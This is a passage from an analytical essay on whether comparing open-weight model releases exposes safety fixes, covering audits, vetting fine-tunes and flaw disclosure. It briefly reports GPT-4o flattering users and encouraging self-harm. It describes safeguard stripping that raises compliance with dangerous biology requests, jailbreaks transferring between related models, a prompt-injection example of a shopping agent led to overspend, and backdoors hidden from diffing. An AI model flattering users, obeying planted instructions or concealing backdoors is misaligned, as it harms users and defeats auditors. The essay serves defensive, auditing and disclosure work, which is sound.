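Someone who works out what a safety update fixed usually already has the unfixed model on their own disk, so they gain from the weight difference only if it provides something the old version doesn't.

### Old versions stay available

Developers can withdraw a closed model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

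An update to an open-weight model also protects people differently than a software patch does. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that a software flaw usually endangers whoever runs the software. Users therefore have a reason to install the fix, and each one who does leaves attackers with one fewer target. If a model gives out instructions for a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. Someone who wants those instructions will keep the old version, however many other people update.

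The new version may not stop that person either. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the stripped models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so the safeguards had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

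The team estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. A model with 80% accuracy would score 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.76 at 95%. The gap between low- and high-compliance scores grew with model size, because larger models were more accurate. The product may overstate the danger, since a model could be worse at answering dangerous questions than at WMDP's multiple-choice ones. The tested models had only ordinary refusal training, so the results don't cover safeguards designed to resist removal. But if an update did erase some knowledge, the old version would still have it.

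For someone who already knows what to ask, then, the weight difference adds almost nothing.

### Hazards that nobody else had noticed

Suppose a developer discovers that its model is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in one type of medical device, and trains it to refuse requests to do so. Anyone who could identify the device from ΔW would learn which of the old version's many abilities is dangerous. Nobody outside the company might otherwise have thought to look there.

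Most hazards are not secret in this way. WMDP contains thousands of public questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and Microsoft named the broad categories its red team tested on Phi-3. A readout of "poison" would therefore reveal nothing new. Identifying an unusual hazard would require a fairly specific readout, but most of the successful experiments recovered only a broad subject.

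Knowing the broad subject of a fix can be enough to find the flaw if guesses are easy to test. In an account Schneier relayed, an open-source maintainer's AI agents found a bug from a rough idea of its topic. Someone with the old version of a model can also test as many guesses as they like in private. But a crash immediately confirms a guess about a software bug, whereas a person who lacks the expertise to attack a medical device may be unable to tell whether the model's answer about it is correct. Nobody appears to have shown that anyone learned of a dangerous ability by comparing two releases, so this remains a reasonable worry without direct evidence.

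### Weaknesses that related models share

There is more reason for concern when an update fixes a way of tricking the model, because the trick may still work on company chatbots that run the old version or a fine-tuned copy of it.

Such copies can stay in use for a long time because no established channel delivers model updates. Zingg and colleagues note that people who run a model offline may never hear of a new version, and that for those who have fine-tuned the old one, the update may not fit their model or may break their system.

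Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 in the code of at least one open-source project, along with 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned descendants. These figures show that a public warning doesn't end a model's use. However, most of the flags concerned file formats that can run malicious code when someone loads the model, so the figures don't show how many models in use have a weakness that a later safety update fixed.

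In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on related models. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and had each model answer every prompt ten times.

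They also measured how similarly the models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations in each model, then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = (neighbours on both lists) / (neighbours on either list)

If two models' lists of 100 neighbours have 50 in common for every prompt, each pair of lists contains 150 different neighbours, and the similarity is 50/150, or one third.

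A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on another well when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters. Training one model to copy another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar and increased the transfer of jailbreaks, so a model trained on a closed model's answers may come to share some of its weaknesses. However, the main measure is how well success on one model predicts success on another, not the share of jailbreaks that work on both.

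Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that fine-tuned models share more jailbreak weaknesses with their parent than with unrelated models. However, when *Snare* (2026) tested a form of defensive fine-tuning, prompts that a program had tuned to break the base models never worked on the protected versions. Fine-tuning for a purpose such as mathematics or coding evidently leaves many weaknesses in place, while fine-tuning aimed at a particular kind of attack can remove them.

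A weakness in a closed model is easier to contain, because its developer can change the model, filter requests and suspend accounts. But the developer has to know about the weakness, and a company that fixed the same weakness in an open-weight model may not have told anyone.

The closest parallel to a software patch is a fix for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that another person's AI system will read. A hidden instruction on a product page might make a shopping agent buy the most expensive item. The victim is the person running the model, so installing the update protects them. Anyone who learns of the weakness can attack those who haven't updated. Nobody appears to have tested whether a weight difference reveals such a fix.

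Even then, an attacker who learned that an update concerned hidden instructions in web pages would still have to find an instruction that works, and the weight difference would at best shorten the search. Goel and colleagues' adapters identified hidden topics but failed to recover a three-digit trigger.

### Checking whether a fix is real

Auditors can use the same comparison to test a developer's claims. They need less information from it than someone trying to discover an unknown fix, because an auditor with the release notes can test the subject named there instead of searching every possible subject. Even WeightWatch's low detection rate for the Zephyr model with RMU would be enough for such a test.

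Readers can refute some of a developer's claims from the weights alone. If a developer says it retrained a model from scratch on filtered data, the new weights should have no systematic relation to the old ones. A small difference that acts along only 16 directions per matrix would show that the developer had fine-tuned the old model instead. If the difference is zero, any fix must be outside the weights.

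Even if the weights changed as expected, the fix may not work. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning and unlearning sometimes only hide a vulnerability better. An auditor therefore also has to test the prompts that used to cause the problem, along with variations on them, and train the model some more to see how quickly the old behaviour returns.

### Catching unwanted changes

An update can also change behaviour it was supposed to leave alone. A fixed set of tests can only detect what its designers thought to measure, which is one reason Kempf and colleagues look for differences without deciding in advance what they might be.

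Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, approach the problem from the other direction. The developer declares which inputs an update is meant to affect before training begins, and an auditor then measures how often decisions change on all other inputs. They call this rate the leakage. If the declared region contains a share m of all inputs, the total share of changed decisions is

φ = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ_out

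where λ_in is the rate of change inside the region and λ_out is the leakage. One update to a Qwen model had a declared region with 8.9% of the inputs and changed 23.7% of the decisions there. These intended changes alone amount to 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1% of all decisions. A rule that no more than 2% of all decisions may change would reject this update even if it had no leakage, which is why the auditor has to measure the two regions separately.

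The measurement needs no correct answers, only the decisions of both versions on the same questions. It also allows the auditor to look at the results after every question and stop as soon as they are good enough. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that leakage is at most 5%, with at most a 5% chance of passing a worse update. If no decision has changed after t questions, the test passes once

(t + 1)·0.95^t ≤ 0.05

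which happens at t = 158. A test with the number of questions fixed in advance would need only 59, so the freedom to stop at any time costs about a hundred extra questions. Each changed decision raises the number further.

Usama and Qadir tried this on models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly with multiple-choice questions. When LoRA updates taught a subject or a policy, only 7% to 36% of the decisions they changed were inside the declared region. Changes outside that region can fail to show up in accuracy scores. After one medical update, accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, yet 9.9% of the decisions on those questions had changed, and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong.

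Training the new version to match the old one's decisions on other prompts in the same format reduced the leakage of LoRA updates three- to sevenfold. One of the two main models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy as a result. After this training, a few hundred to a few thousand questions were enough to certify leakage of at most 5%.

The method doesn't yet work for open-ended conversation. Batching the same requests differently changes tiny rounding errors, and this alone altered the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers. An auditor can't certify 5% leakage when batching changes more answers than that.

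Regulators have a use for such evidence because some rules depend on someone being able to check whether an update stayed within its declared limits. The EU AI Act waives a new assessment for some changes that the original assessment covered in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications beforehand.

### Vetting other people's fine-tunes

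A safety evaluation covers only the model tested. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues, a release that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates them before use. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), an organisation that wants to use someone else's fine-tuned model can deploy, block or patch it, but usually has to choose without knowing exactly how the supplier trained it.

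The weight difference helps most in vetting a supplier's fine-tune, because it contains exactly what the supplier changed. The parent model is usually public, the fine-tuning is often narrow, and it was the last stage of training. Researchers developed and tested most of the methods under these same conditions. WeightWatch's success with backdoors, TRACE's with harmful compliance and the Activation Difference Lens's with false facts are therefore direct evidence that such methods can help vet fine-tunes, but only indirect evidence that an attacker could read a company's safety update.

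Vetting still requires controls, because an auditor who treated refusal words in a readout as proof of a backdoor would reject models that had only learned to refuse. A malicious supplier may also try to hide a change. In their November 2026 comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues found no diffing method that withstood every form of concealment they tried. According to Zingg and colleagues, a backdoor can in theory be undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights.

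Many organisations don't yet run even much simpler checks. An organisation could detect an altered copy of a well-known model by comparing the downloaded file's hash (a short code computed from its contents) with the hash the developer published. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the code patterns they examined, that projects verified where a flagged model came from.

### How much a developer can hide

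A developer worried that attackers will read a fix can make the weight difference less informative. Each method protects something different, and most also hinder the people who need the fix.

The easiest option for developers is to release the fix together with other changes. This hides which hazard was fixed better than it hides that a fix was made. WeightWatch detected refusal training in OLMo, for example, but weapons and drugs never appeared in its labels. The main drawback is that if the fix has to wait for the next large release, honest users keep the flawed version longer, much as Firefox users wait for a patch that Mozilla has already published. Bundling also makes it harder to find out which change caused a new problem.

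Mixing ordinary examples into the safety training takes little extra effort, and developers often do it anyway so that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests. It only partly hides what the training changed, since Diff Mining still worked at mixing ratios where the Activation Difference Lens largely failed. Mixing can also weaken what the model learns, so developers who rely on it have to check that the fix still works.

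Training a new model from scratch removes almost everything useful from ΔW, and Zingg and colleagues consider it the only way to be certain that a vulnerability is gone, but it is much too slow and expensive for an urgent fix. Filtering the training data can add little to the expense. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used for *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But developers may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run. Filtering also seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for behaviour such as toxicity or for very narrow topics, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Even a successful retraining leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that anyone can find by questioning both versions.

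Fixing the problem outside the weights makes ΔW zero. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works well on a company's own servers because users can't read it or switch it off, but they can do both if they download the model. A published filter may even be easier to study than a weight difference, and Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's safeguards helps attackers. Users can also leave out a learned prefix patch. For open-weight models, fixes outside the weights therefore mainly protect companies and users who want protection.

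A developer could instead make the fix as easy as possible for others to adopt. Khan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a weight difference can carry over to related models, so a developer might publish the safety change separately for people to add to their own fine-tunes. This would help the derivatives that never receive updates. But it would also give attackers the safety change without the unrelated training that makes an ordinary release hard to interpret, so a developer can't fully combine easy adoption with concealment.

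Deliberately disguising the weight difference, as UnlearnShield does, has the worst side effects. A disguise that hides a fix from attackers also hides it from auditors, who would then have to rely on the developer's account of what changed. If disguised updates became normal, a supplier hiding a backdoor would look less suspicious.

Developers can restore some of this access by giving auditors information withheld from the public, such as the model version from just before the safety training. Usama and Qadir's scheme suggests another way, in which the developer publishes only a hash of the declared region before training. The hash later proves that the developer didn't rewrite the declaration to suit the results. It also keeps the declaration secret, as long as the developer adds enough random characters to stop people from guessing it. The developer could share the declaration with an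 auditor in confidence and publish it after users have had time to update.

### Telling other people about the flaw

Software companies face the same tension between secrecy and warning, and they handle it through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and they publish the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so users can check whether their version has it.

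AI developers have only parts of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight involved some coordination with other organisations. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with rival companies whose models might have the same weakness. They judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

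Their own system, FLARE-AI, turns one form into a standard report that the person can send to several developers, agencies and databases. It requires only six answers and by default stores no reports, which matters because a central list of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* had earlier proposed a framework with an independent panel to settle disputes about what counts as a flaw.

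Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how reports can also enter the system that the university's CERT Coordination Center uses for software flaws. The center's experts can then look for the same weakness in other products and contact the companies concerned, which a report that stays with one vendor would not reach.

Warning downstream users before publishing a fix is harder with open weights, because the developer often doesn't know who those users are. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends letting organisations subscribe to reports by tag, so that anyone responsible for a system based on Llama 3.3 could subscribe to that tag. Many fine-tunes on Hugging Face already list their parent model, which is how Nguyen and colleagues traced the derivatives of flagged models. The platform could use the same information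 to notify the owners of those fine-tunes. But attackers can subscribe too, so an early warning would have to go to a limited group, such as large hosting companies, and smaller users would hear later.

It is also unclear how long such a head start should last. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, raises this question for jailbreaks that work on any request, which affect everyone who uses the model. A few weeks of secrecy about a prompt-injection flaw could let many users update before attackers learn of it. But no period of secrecy would help with a dangerous capability in an old open-weight model, because the people most likely to misuse it will never update.

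Some experts think models should not be given CVE numbers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is still doing what its weights make it do, and that the fault lies with an application that fails to control the requests. NVIDIA also argues that a CVE number should help people find and fix a specific flaw, whereas all models are susceptible to jailbreaks. It allows one possible exception for models that someone has deliberately poisoned.

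This argument is convincing for jailbreaks in general but less so for a weakness that one release has and the next doesn't. If the affected version had a CVE number, companies would learn from it that their chatbots need an update, and owners of fine-tunes would learn that they may have inherited the problem. People in software security seem open to working more closely with AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes an official at the EU's cybersecurity agency who would welcome AI companies among the organisations that can assign CVE numbers. There were 502 such organisations in March 2026.

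A developer could openly disclose the affected versions, the general kind of weakness and its test results, but share the prompts that exploit the weakness only with people who have to check their own models. Dombrowski and colleagues did something similar when they released more than a thousand dangerous questions for testing models but withheld the answers. Naming a hazard that is already on every developer's list helps an attacker very little, and it tells the owner of a fine-tuned model what to test. A short delay in disclosure is easier to justify when the fix is for an unusual hazard or an attack on other users.
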